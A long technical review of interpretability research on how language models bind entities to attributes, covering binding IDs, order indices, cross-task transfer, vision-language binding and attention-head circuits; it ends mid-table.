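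A bilinear comparison would behave in this way. Let $v_{E_0}$ and $v_{A_0}$ be the labels of the first pair, and $v_{E_1}$ and $v_{A_1}$ those of the second. When the question names the first entity, the right attribute beats the wrong one by $v_{E_0}^\top H(v_{A_0} - v_{A_1})$. When it names the second, the right attribute wins by $v_{E_1}^\top H(v_{A_1} - v_{A_0})$. The sum of the two margins is

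$$(v_{E_0} - v_{E_1})^\top H\,(v_{A_0} - v_{A_1}).$$

The sum contains only differences between labels, so the unknown constants cancel again. It is zero when the labels are the same, and it quadruples when the distance between them doubles.

In the four-number example, where entities and attributes have identical tags, the sum is the squared distance between the tags. If the first pair's tag is (1, 0), a second tag of (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.02, the usual (0, 1) gives 2, and the extrapolated (−1, 2) gives 8. With calibrated scores, even 0.02 would in principle be enough to tell the pairs apart. But real activations vary from text to text, and that variation would obscure such a small margin.

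The experiment thus supports more than continuity, because $H$ could have made the sum negative in some directions, and accuracy there would have dropped below 50%. Feng and Steinhardt found no such region in the plane they examined. They suggest that certain attention heads compare the labels, but they did not look for those heads in this experiment.

### Does a successful exchange prove the formula?

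The interventions show what happens when someone adds the difference vector. Whether the model's own activations are sums is a separate question. To see the gap, add a term for everything that depends on the particular combination of country and label:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k) + g(a,k).$$

Any function of $a$ and $k$ can be written in this form, with $g$ averaging to zero over the countries for each label and over the labels for each country. Under the additive formula, the *interaction term* $g$ is zero.

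Averaging cannot detect $g$, because $g$ averages to zero and drops out of $\Delta_A(1)$. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ therefore leaves an error, because France keeps the interaction term $g(\text{France},0)$ instead of the $g(\text{France},1)$ it would have if it had really come second. The answers reversed almost perfectly, so this error evidently has little effect on them. It could still be large if it lies in directions that the model doesn't use to choose an answer.

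Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply instead of adding, provide an example. Let France be (1, 0) and Thailand (0, 1), and let label 0 be (1, 0) and label 1 be (0, 1). Each token has its own table, with countries as rows and labels as columns. The average table for second place minus the average table for first place is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

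Adding it to France in first place gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{whereas France in second place is}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two tables are different, but suppose the model reads the label by adding up each column and the country by adding up each row. In both tables, the columns add up to (0, 1), which is label 1, and the rows add up to (1, 0), which is France. This model would get a perfect score on the mean intervention test even though it binds by multiplying vectors.

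A two-way analysis of variance would measure $g$ directly in the activations instead of inferring it from the answers. Researchers would collect activations for many countries in every place, average them for each combination of country and place, and calculate how much of the variance between these averages comes from the country, the place and their interaction. In the tensor example, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance, so this test would detect the multiplication. Yan and colleagues use this criterion for task vectors, which count as additive in their framework only if the interaction between task and current token is negligible. Feng and Steinhardt did not measure the interaction for binding.

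Later work often assumes additivity. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026), for example, assumes that binding IDs are approximately linear and shifts the queries and keys of attention heads by differences between averages. A successful shift is further evidence that the additive part is enough to control behaviour, but it still doesn't determine the size of $g$.

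Some evidence suggests that the shifted activations do not quite match natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, repeated the mean intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the altered activations with those of entities and attributes that naturally occurred in the other place, and found that the two sets differed by more than their baseline for natural activations. If the formula were exact and everything else varied equally in both places, shifting one set of activations should have reproduced the other. An interaction term could explain the mismatch, but so could the order of reading, because only the second country's activations can reflect the other pair and so may be distributed differently.

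Such a mismatch can mislead, as Grant and colleagues showed with a tiny network that distinguishes class A from class B. The inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. It does so only because of a unit that adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This unit outputs 0.5 for the altered input but zero for all four natural inputs, so the intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

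Grant and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not by itself invalidate a method, and whether real models have such routes is an empirical question. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for them in four models, using tasks about grammatical number and pronouns. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units going outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the grammatical number task did when the researchers trained a patch that could not use the directions that carry the real signal. Training a patch this way searches for such routes, while averaging does not. The figures are therefore mildly reassuring about mean interventions, but Liu and Chen did not test binding, and their check often misses routes in which each individual unit stays within its usual range.

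Even if the formula held exactly, $b_A(k)$ might contain more than a label. The difference vector is the average activation for the second attribute minus the average for the first, so it includes any other differences between the two positions that the activations encode. In the CAPITALS texts, the first name follows the word "Context" and a colon, while the second follows a full stop, and only the second country has another country before it. If the activations encode these differences, the intervention swaps them along with the label. Order of mention is an obvious candidate for this extra information. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction that encodes it and affects the binding.

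Some of this extra content may play no part in binding. Feng and colleagues looked for the binding subspace another way, by measuring how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its activations. In texts with three pairs, exchanging the contents of their 50-dimensional subspace switched the second and third labels more reliably than doing the same with the subspace spanned by the difference vectors. One explanation they offer is that difference vectors contain systematic errors unrelated to binding, though labels that vary from text to text could have the same effect. Feng and Steinhardt found that the difference vectors often work in texts with other wording too, where they should fail if they consisted mainly of content left over from the CAPITALS sentences.

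## Do the same binding vectors work in other tasks, models and kinds of input?

Feng and Steinhardt tested how well binding vectors from one task work in another by replacing the vectors in CAPITALS texts with vectors estimated on a different task.

They used texts with three pairs. At the k-th attribute, the change was

$$Z_{A_k} \to Z_{A_k} - \Delta_A^{\text{CAPITALS}}(k) + \Delta_A^{\text{source}}(k),$$

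and they changed the entities in the same way, with the difference vectors for entities. The first pair stays as it is, because both difference vectors are zero for $k = 0$. The subtraction gives all three pairs the first pair's label, which brings accuracy close to chance, 0.33 in this case. Accuracy can then recover only if the added vectors work as labels in CAPITALS.

| Source of the added vectors | Typical text | Calibrated accuracy | Mean log probability |
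|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| SHAPES | The square is red. | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| BIOS | About Alice: (a short biography) | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| Zero vectors | – | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 | −2.15 |

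In the first row, the addition undoes the subtraction, so no other source is likely to exceed its accuracy of 0.88. Accuracy without labels is 0.30. Vectors from PARALLEL close nearly all of the gap between 0.30 and 0.88, those from FRUITS close about 86% of it, and those from SHAPES about 71%. FRUITS gives higher accuracy than SHAPES but a slightly worse log probability, so it is uncertain which of the two works better.

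In CAPITALS, Alice and France share a sentence, so the vectors might only encode "first sentence" and "second sentence". PARALLEL puts all the pairs in one sentence and lists every entity before any attribute, yet its vectors work almost perfectly. FRUITS keeps the names but changes the relation and the attributes. SHAPES uses colours instead of people as the entities and shapes as the attributes. Each shape comes before its colour, so the model can't have derived the label on "square" from "red", which it had not yet processed.

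BIOS is a weak test because its attributes are biographies many tokens long, from which the model has to infer a person's occupation. Feng and Steinhardt did not expect interventions on these attributes to work. The low accuracy may therefore come from poorly estimated vectors rather than a different way of binding. Still, the accuracy of 0.47 is above chance. If the vectors for the biographies had contained nothing useful, the model could not have told the three countries apart, however good the vectors for the names were.

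Vectors can transfer successfully between tasks without being the same in each. The grid experiment showed that a model can use labels quite far from its usual ones. Vectors from FRUITS could therefore differ from those of CAPITALS in length and direction and still work, because the researchers replaced the labels on both the names and the countries. A stricter test would replace only the names' labels and check whether they still match the countries' own labels.

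### Larger models, longer questions and a third term

Feng and Steinhardt also repeated the cyclic exchange of three labels in LLaMA and Pythia models of different sizes. The exchange was more effective in larger models, and they concluded that every sufficiently large model in the two families uses binding IDs. They found this encouraging for research on model internals, since it suggests that representations can become more structured with scale.

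Part of the trend may arise because a small model that doesn't know the capitals, or can't follow the prompt, has no correct answers for an exchange to redirect. Li and Webb found binding IDs in small networks, so a model doesn't have to be large to use them. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested the newer models Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on ten binding tasks with different subjects and sentence structures. In all ten, the models relied mainly on order of mention except in the middle of a text, so the answer's position mattered more than the text's subject.

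CAPITALS already requires a small inference, from France to Paris. A task called ONEHOP adds another. The context might say that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question then adds that the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, the person living in Paris likes tan, and so on for two other cities, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Because this is harder, the researchers used LLaMA-65b:

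| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Attributes | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The unaltered model gave the right colour only about three quarters of the time, and after a single exchange it gave the other person's colour about as often. The exchange therefore worked about as well as the model's accuracy on the task allowed, although the numbers look less impressive than the near-zero accuracies in CAPITALS. The new binding also carries through to later steps. Once Elizabeth is bound to Scotland, the model gives rust as the colour she likes.

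The last extension adds a third term. In a sentence such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", a name, a country and a hobby belong together, and a question can give any two of them and ask for the third. In each test, Feng and Steinhardt kept one term the same in both sentences, used a second in the question and expected the third as the answer, which gives six arrangements. In all six, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, between 0.00 and 0.03 after a single exchange, and at least 0.99 after a double one, regardless of which kind of word served as the entity and which as the attribute. The results are better than in CAPITALS, probably because the model only has to copy a word. But with one term constant, two labels are enough to tell the sentences apart, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle four sentences in which Carol and Samuel each appear with both Italy and Japan.

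### A multiple-choice task without binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model binds differently. The prompt lists two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", and then gives a film review to classify. Because the options come first, the model has to store which letter belongs to which option before the review determines which one it will need. Here the options are the entities and the letters are the attributes. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this unusual order, so they used tulu-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions.

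They patched between two prompts that differ only in the letters:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | C: Negative | A: Positive |
| Source | A: Negative | C: Positive |

If the model used binding IDs, the activations at "Negative" would encode that word and the label of the first option. Both are the same in the two prompts, and the letters would matter only at their own tokens, so copying these activations from the source should change nothing.

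The researchers copied the end of each option line from the source into the original, lengthening the copied part from nothing to the whole line. The model used the original letters when nothing was copied and almost always used the source's letters when the whole line was copied. Copying only "ative" (the last piece of "Negative") and the whitespace after it was enough to make the model switch almost completely.

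Those two tokens and the word before them are identical in both prompts, and "Negative" comes first both times. Only the letters differ, so the activations at "ative" must have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. The model stores the letter together with the option, and the activations at the letter no longer affect the answer.

Patching identical words revealed this. Unlike exchanging France for Italy, it changes neither the word nor the label, so any effect must come from something else in the text that the activations encode. In CAPITALS, the equivalent effect would have been for Carol's name to move along with Italy, which did not happen.

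The evidence for the exception comes from one task and one model. Tulu-13b differs from LLaMA-30b in size and training, so it isn't clear whether the multiple-choice format or the additional training causes the exception.

### Binding words to objects in an image

A vision-language model divides an image into small squares called patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a language model processes these vectors and the text as one sequence. An object in the image can then be the entity, and a word in the text can be its attribute.

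Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, looked for binding IDs in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model of this kind. Their task is also called Shapes. The image might show a green sphere and a red cube, while the text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model is then asked which item the sphere contains. Only the image shows that the sphere is green, so the model needs both the image and the text to answer "P".

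The researchers first replaced the patches of the sphere with those of an object from another image, say a yellow cone. When they then asked about the cone, the mean log probability of the first item rose from −12.12 to −9.41, close to the −9.29 that it had for the sphere before the patch. The text still described a green object, so the cone must have taken over the sphere's item without matching its colour. Next, they estimated difference vectors and exchanged labels:

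| Labels exchanged | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object patches | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Item letters | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object patches and item letters | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 1.00. The difference vectors came from images and texts with other shapes, other colours and lower-case letters, so they did not depend on particular content.

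Exchanging the labels of the colour words had no effect, even though these words are the only link between the image and the items. Saravanan and colleagues expected this because the object and its item still share a label. The model apparently uses the colour while reading, to give the letter "P" the right label, and then answers without it.

The experiment covers one model and rendered images of two objects in fixed places. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) object that such images are so simple that matching words to objects is trivial. A more specific problem is that the places are fixed, so the difference vector for the patches also includes the difference between the two places.

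Later work suggests that the label encodes place. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied seven vision-language models in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* and found that the models keep track of objects by "position IDs", which encode where an object is and not what it looks like. In Qwen models, these IDs mainly encode relative position. An object in the centre of the image got a different ID depending on whether it was, for example, the top left or the bottom right of a group of four. The IDs can also be changed by addition. In an earlier version, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) added the average difference between two places to the attention keys of one object and subtracted it from those of another. Qwen2-VL then reported the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases.

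Assouel and colleagues also tested whether position IDs transfer between tasks. They estimated the IDs while models completed a description of an image, then added the correct object's ID while the models answered questions such as "What colour is the object directly above the red square?" Accuracy rose in the five models that had room for improvement. The models did not become better at spatial reasoning, since the added ID gave them the correct object's location. But they could use this information only because they encode positions similarly in both tasks.

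Where models store this information is less clear. Assouel and colleagues located it in the patches of each object. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models on rows and columns of three objects. They found that exchanging whole strips of the image, including the background, reliably changed the answer, while exchanging only the objects' patches did not. They traced most of the order information to the vision encoder, which spreads it across the image, and found that the language model can partly rebuild it when it is missing. This may explain why Saravanan and colleagues got the best results when they also patched a margin three patches wide around each object. With that margin, the patched region for an object of 5 × 5 patches is 11 × 11, and most of it is background.

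Cui and colleagues' finding also holds for photographs. When they added the directions that encode order to every image patch, choosing the strength for each image, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose from 0.60 to 0.82. Random directions raised it to only 0.65.

Images also have an exception, which resembles direct binding. Hasani and colleagues marked the rows of an image with symbols such as & and @ and asked Qwen2.5-VL what was in a given row. When they moved an object's activations to another row, the model still reported the object under its old symbol in 98% of cases. The activations must have contained the symbol itself, rather than an abstract label for "third row", because the model was also right 86% of the time when the new image used entirely different symbols and the question asked about the old one.

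Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, gave a LLaVA model the Shapes task with the text in one language and the question in another. Accuracy never fell below 0.90, but the average gap in log probability between the right and the wrong item shrank from 5.45 when everything was in English to 2.80 for a Mandarin text with an Arabic question. They interpret this as weaker binding, but the gap measures only how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and it could also shrink because the model understands the question less well.

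### When source and target have the same order

In every text task in the transfer table, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second. This is true even of PARALLEL, where the word "respectively" makes the pairing explicit. A vector that means "second of its kind" would therefore transfer from FRUITS to CAPITALS just as well as an abstract label for the pair. The high accuracies rule out labels that depend on particular words or on the relation of living somewhere, but they don't show whether the vectors label pairs abstractly or record order.

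A source task with crossed pairs could test whether the vectors tie entities to their attributes or only record order. Suppose that its texts list two people and two countries and state that the first person lives in the second country. If an entity and its attribute share a label, the second country has the first person's label, and the difference vector for countries points the opposite way. Transferring the vectors to CAPITALS texts with two pairs would then reverse the model's answers. If the vectors only record order, the answers would stay correct.

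*Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) tested four models on videos in which four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, each said the name of a country. The animals spoke in a random order, unrelated to their places. To find out who said "Japan", the models first retrieved when the word was spoken, then converted that time into a place on the screen, and then retrieved the animal there. Patching supported each step, but the prompt had already named the speakers of the other three countries, so a model could also have found the answer by elimination. Without that help, the models often failed, mainly at converting time into place. The label on the word recorded its turn in the conversation, while the label on the animal recorded its place on the screen, so the two did not share a label.

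## Does a binding ID record more than the order of mention?

In the text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the label on Thailand could be one of three things. It could be a *token position*, such as 32nd in the prompt. It could be an *order index*, which records that Thailand is the second country, however many tokens come before it. Or it could be an *abstract label* that matches Bob's and carries no other information.

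The rotary-embedding test is evidence against the idea that a binding ID records token position. It doesn't show whether the ID records order of mention or is an abstract label, because any record of order would have moved along with the activations. The definition doesn't settle this either, since Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID abstract but number the IDs in order of mention.

A binding ID could be an abstract label and still record the order of mention. A model has to compute its labels from something in the text, and the order of mention is an obvious source that doesn't depend on the words. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant numbers tickets in order of arrival but uses them to match coats to owners, so a coat gets its owner's number even if it reaches the rack last. If Bob lives in Thailand, a model could likewise give Thailand Bob's number, or it could give Thailand the number two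 because it is the second country mentioned. The two numbers are the same in texts where the first person always lives in the first country.

### A direction that tracks order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for the order index itself. Each of their texts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on) and ended with an unfinished sentence that served as the question, such as "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and the objects are their attributes. The researchers ran 1,000 such texts through Llama2-7B and saved the activations at the box letter in that final sentence.

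They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The method receives only the activations, not their order. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up by order index along the first component. In the other layers, the seven groups were mixed together. The same pattern appeared in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code.

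To find out whether the model uses this direction, the researchers changed the activation at the first box's letter in the question:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v).$$

Here $x$ is the activation in layer 8, $B$ extracts its first two components, $v = 2.5$ is the length of a step along the first component, $\beta$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha = 3$ scales the change. As printed, the formula also enlarges the existing component, so the activation would change even with zero steps. Three of the paper's examples show the effect. The unaltered model should name the first object in each row.

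| Objects in order of mention | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |
| cross, ice, ring, plane, clock, paper, engine | ice | ring | ring | clock | paper | engine |

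Each row contains one error, in which the model skips an object and names a neighbour twice. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each order index covers a range of values, while the step has a fixed length. Suppose the ranges for the first five boxes end at 2, 4, 7, 8 and 10. Starting from 0.5, steps of length 2 lead to 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The model therefore names the second object, the third, the third again and the fifth, as in the first row.

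The averages show the same trend, including for five other relations in which people sell, move or push things. Each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its order index. An intervention that merely damaged the activation would not make the model go through the objects in the order of the text, and there would be no reason for a single direction to do so if the labels were unrelated codewords.

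A second version of the experiment used measured averages instead of a chosen step. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the first box from that for the k-th box, kept only the part of the difference within the two components, and added it to the activation for the first box. The answers shifted in much the same way, so changing only the directions that encode order was enough to redirect them. This mean intervention applies to a token of the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt apply their difference vectors to the names and countries in the text.

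### Ruling out token position

A box with a higher order index also has a higher token position, so the direction might have tracked token position instead. The simplest control was to put filler, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list, which changes every box's token position but not its order index. The first component correlated strongly with the order index and hardly at all with the length of the filler. However, a model with rotary embeddings would pass this test easily, because its attention depends only on the distances between tokens, and filler at the start does not change the distances between the boxes and the question.

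In another, stricter control, Dai and colleagues inserted a long string of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first and second pairs. If a step along the direction changed a token position, one step from the first box would now lead to an interjection, and the model would have no reason to name the second object. But the intervention worked about as well as before.

The researchers also repeated a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z", until boxes with different order indices had the same token position. The direction was still visible. The repeated clause adds tokens but no new box, so this result suggests that the index counts distinct boxes.

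In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) tested newer models with lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat". Zhou measured how the activation at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another, then averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the activation for a question about a list with new names and foods should make the model answer from a different fact. The model gave the intended food in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.01% when random vectors were added.

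Zhou then added filler between the facts, so that order and distance sometimes pointed to different facts. In those cases, the answers matched order more often than distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. Names didn't determine the vector either. When Zhou swapped the sentences in a list of two facts, the change in the vector from asking about one person to asking about the other largely reversed direction, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93, where −1 means opposite directions.

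The code for order seems to have more than one dimension, though. In Qwen, the average activations for four facts form a tetrahedron, so each index has a partly distinct direction. Feng and Steinhardt's three binding vectors likewise form a triangle. The direction that Dai and colleagues found probably captures only part of this code.

### The order of what?

In lists like these, the second person, the second fact and the second food all belong together. Zhou separated the order of people from the order of facts and foods with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", where Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. For questions of this kind, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's place in the order than to the average for the name's place in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

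Zhou's interventions supported the same conclusion. When Zhou chose the vector by the order of the facts, the model gave the intended answer in 65% of cases for Qwen, 34% for Gemma and 12% for Llama. When Zhou chose it by the order of the names, the models never gave the answer that this order predicted.

The model therefore can't get this index by counting people. It has to connect Carol with the second fact before the activation at the end of the question can contain "second". But the foods in these texts always appear in the same order as the facts, so the pear is also the second food. The activation could contain the index of either the fact or the food.

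Dai and colleagues tried unequal numbers of boxes and objects. In one version, the first three objects were in the first box, the next two in the second and the last two in the third. They compared the activations for boxes and objects along the order direction, and took each object's activation from a question such as "The coffee is in". Objects tended to be closer to their own box than to others. If the order direction recorded only each word's place in its own list, the third object should have been closest to the third box, even though it was in the first.

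This is some evidence for a shared index, but the objects still came in the same order as their boxes, so any quantity that increases through the text would put an object near its box. Asking where the coffee is may already cause the model to retrieve the box's index.

A shorter version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, from March 2025, used a less regular order, in which one box held the first, third and sixth objects. In the cloakroom analogy, this box and its three objects would share one number. The researchers instead measured how well the activation at the box predicted the objects' own order indices. Predicting them well took more than 20 directions, whereas one was nearly enough when each box held one object. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the activation at a queried box can contain its objects' places in the order as well as its own.

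### Order without binding

In the last control, Dai and colleagues removed the relation between box and object by rewriting the texts so that nothing was in a box. They mentioned an apple, put Box E somewhere else, and described the bell and Box F as "scattered around". Every object and box kept its order index. The correlation between objects and boxes along the order direction fell only slightly, so the researchers concluded that the direction mainly encodes order and not the relation.

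Calling this direction a binding signal by itself would therefore be misleading. If matching indices were proof of binding, the apple would be in Box E, but the text places them apart. The model can still use the index to find an answer when a question assumes that the box contains something. The interventions are evidence for that use, while the control shows that the index is present even without it.

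The control doesn't rule out other information about the relation in the activations. Two lists that both run from first to last will correlate along an order direction whether or not the model also represents which thing is in which.

One of Zhou's controls suggests a closer connection between order and facts. Zhou computed vectors from a list of names in the same order as in the full text, but without any facts. These led to the intended answer in at most 3.9% of cases, while vectors of the same length from full texts did so in 71% in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. A list of names evidently doesn't produce the index that directs retrieval, at least not at the end of the question. But without the facts the question has no answer, so the model may have had nothing to retrieve.

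### Labels made from order indices

The studies by Dai and Zhou changed activations in the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) also examined the tokens of the text, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper proposes that the model gives each character, container and drink an order index, marking it as the first or second of its type, and then copies the indices of the character and the container to the drink.

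One experiment used two versions of a story that differed only in the order of their two sentences. The researchers replaced the activations at each drink with those at the same drink in the other version. Carla has coffee in both versions, so if the model relied on a copy of her name stored at "coffee", its answer would have stayed the same. Instead, the model named the other drink, most reliably when the researchers patched layers 33 to 38. The activations at a drink must therefore contain order-dependent information that the model uses to choose its answer.

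This doesn't yet show whether "coffee" contains Carla's index or its own. In another experiment that helps to decide this, the researchers replaced the activations at the characters and containers with those from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The model switched to the other drink when they froze the activations at the drinks, with the clearest effect in layers 20 to 34, but not when they let the model recompute those activations.

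If the model had numbered the drinks by counting them, a new number for Carla would have changed the answer in both cases. The result makes sense if the drinks get their numbers from the characters and containers, as a coat in the cloakroom gets its owner's number. When the characters' and containers' numbers change, the drinks' recomputed numbers change with them and still match.

In the account by Prakash and colleagues, a drink also keeps its own order index, which the model retrieves before the word "coffee". If the models that Zhou studied do something similar, that would explain why a question about Carol, the third person, leads to an activation for "second", the pear's position among the foods. The model would then use the entity's index, copied to the attribute, for matching, and the attribute's own index to find the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reviews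 a similar proposal for multiple-choice questions, in which a model first finds the correct option's place in the list and then uses that place to produce the letter.

These results best fit the view that models build binding IDs from order indices. They don't fit well with the two being identical, because a word has a place in its own list even without any binding, and Carol's place differs from the index the model uses. They also don't fit with the two merely coinciding, because changing only the order information changes the answer. The evidence for copying is narrow, since it comes from stories with two characters in which the first character always has the first drink.

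Models can also base retrieval on something other than order, which *Mixing Mechanisms* found unreliable in the middle of long lists. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using texts with up to eight objects. The text-only models relied on position, while the others mainly matched the content of the question.

### Separating order from binding

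Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They examined activations only in the question, so they can't explain how the order index arises in the text or how it gets from there to the question. They inferred a change of binding ID from the model's answers rather than observing it directly. They asked the model what a box contains, but not where an object is. All their texts were synthetic, and they did not identify the parts of the model that create or use the order direction.

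A more decisive experiment would need crossed pairs, in which a country's place in the list of countries differs from its resident's place in the list of people. The people have to be mentioned first, so that the activation at a country can contain the index of the person who lives there. An example is "Alice and Bob are friends. Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand." Alice is the first person mentioned, but she lives in the second country mentioned.

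Two source texts could then change one order at a time. One would begin with "Bob and Alice are friends" and leave the rest alone. The other would keep the first sentence and exchange the last two. In all three texts, Bob lives in France and Alice in Thailand. Researchers would copy the activations at "France" and "Thailand" from a source into the original, freeze everything else, and ask where each person lives. The possible contents of those activations predict different answers:

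| What the activation at a country contains | First sentence changed | Last two sentences exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own order index | Same answers | Reversed |
| The index of the person, by order of introduction | Reversed | Same answers |
| Something tied to the person's name | Same answers | Same answers |

The first row would also cover an index for the sentence as a whole. Adding a sentence that mentions no country could separate that index from the country's own. A model that keeps both kinds of index at a country might give mixed results, and patching one layer at a time could then show which layers use each.

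In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui describe bindings as cells in a grid of entities and relations. In a related test, they changed the order of later mentions while keeping the order in which the text introduced the entities, and the overall structure of the activations remained stable. This favours order of introduction over order of latest mention, as in the second row, but it concerns how the activations are arranged. Only exchanging activations would show which index the model uses to match Alice with Thailand.

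## How does the model match a question to the right attribute?

Feng and Steinhardt changed the activations of a text and then had the model answer questions about it. Their experiments show what the text's tokens store, but not which parts of the model read it. The reading must happen in the attention steps, because only they move information between tokens. Each attention step consists of many parallel *heads*, each with its own query, key and value weights. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the task is to find which of the 1,024 heads connect the question to the answer.

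### A circuit for finding what is in a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this connection in Llama-7B. They used texts like Dai and colleagues' seven-box ones, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on, followed by "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the text but after it in the question, so the model can't find the answer by looking for a matching string of words.

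The researchers used *path patching*, which replaces the output of one head with its output from another text, but lets the change reach only one chosen part of the model. The other text had random boxes, objects and questions. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the correct object, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 would score −0.25. They began with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the text. This gave four groups, which they lettered in order of discovery. In the order in which the model uses them, they are:

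| Group | Heads | Where they work | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | "F" in the text | The clause about Box F |
| C | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the text |
| B | 7 | Last token | "F" in the question |
| A | 40 | Last token, mostly in later layers | "apple" |

The heads in groups D, C and B pass information along as values, from the clause to the question and then to the last token. The heads in group A instead use the information from group B to form their queries, which determine where they attend. They then fetch "apple" directly from the token "apple".

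This is an indirect way to answer, because the activation at "F" can already contain the word "apple", and the model could have carried that word along the same route. It apparently carries a reference to the object's place instead. The reference can't be the letter F alone, because "apple" comes before "F" and its activation can't depend on text that comes after it.

To find out what the reference is, Prakash and colleagues patched heads between texts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the original text lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box. The other text lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third. Patching in a head that carries the word should make the model answer "computer", whereas a head that carries the place should make it answer "cross", which is correct in neither text. The heads in group A carried the word, and most of those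 in groups B and C carried the place. None of the tests showed an effect for group D, so its role is inferred from what its heads attend to.

Further tests suggest that the place is an order index. Adding words between an object and its box had little effect on the results, but adding a clause at the start of the other text had a larger one. The model gave the answer predicted without counting the extra clause in 25% of cases when that clause came at the start, compared with 31% when it came at the end. We would expect this difference if the model counts clauses from the start.

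### How much the circuit explains

To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. They did this in Llama-7B and in three models made from it by further training:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
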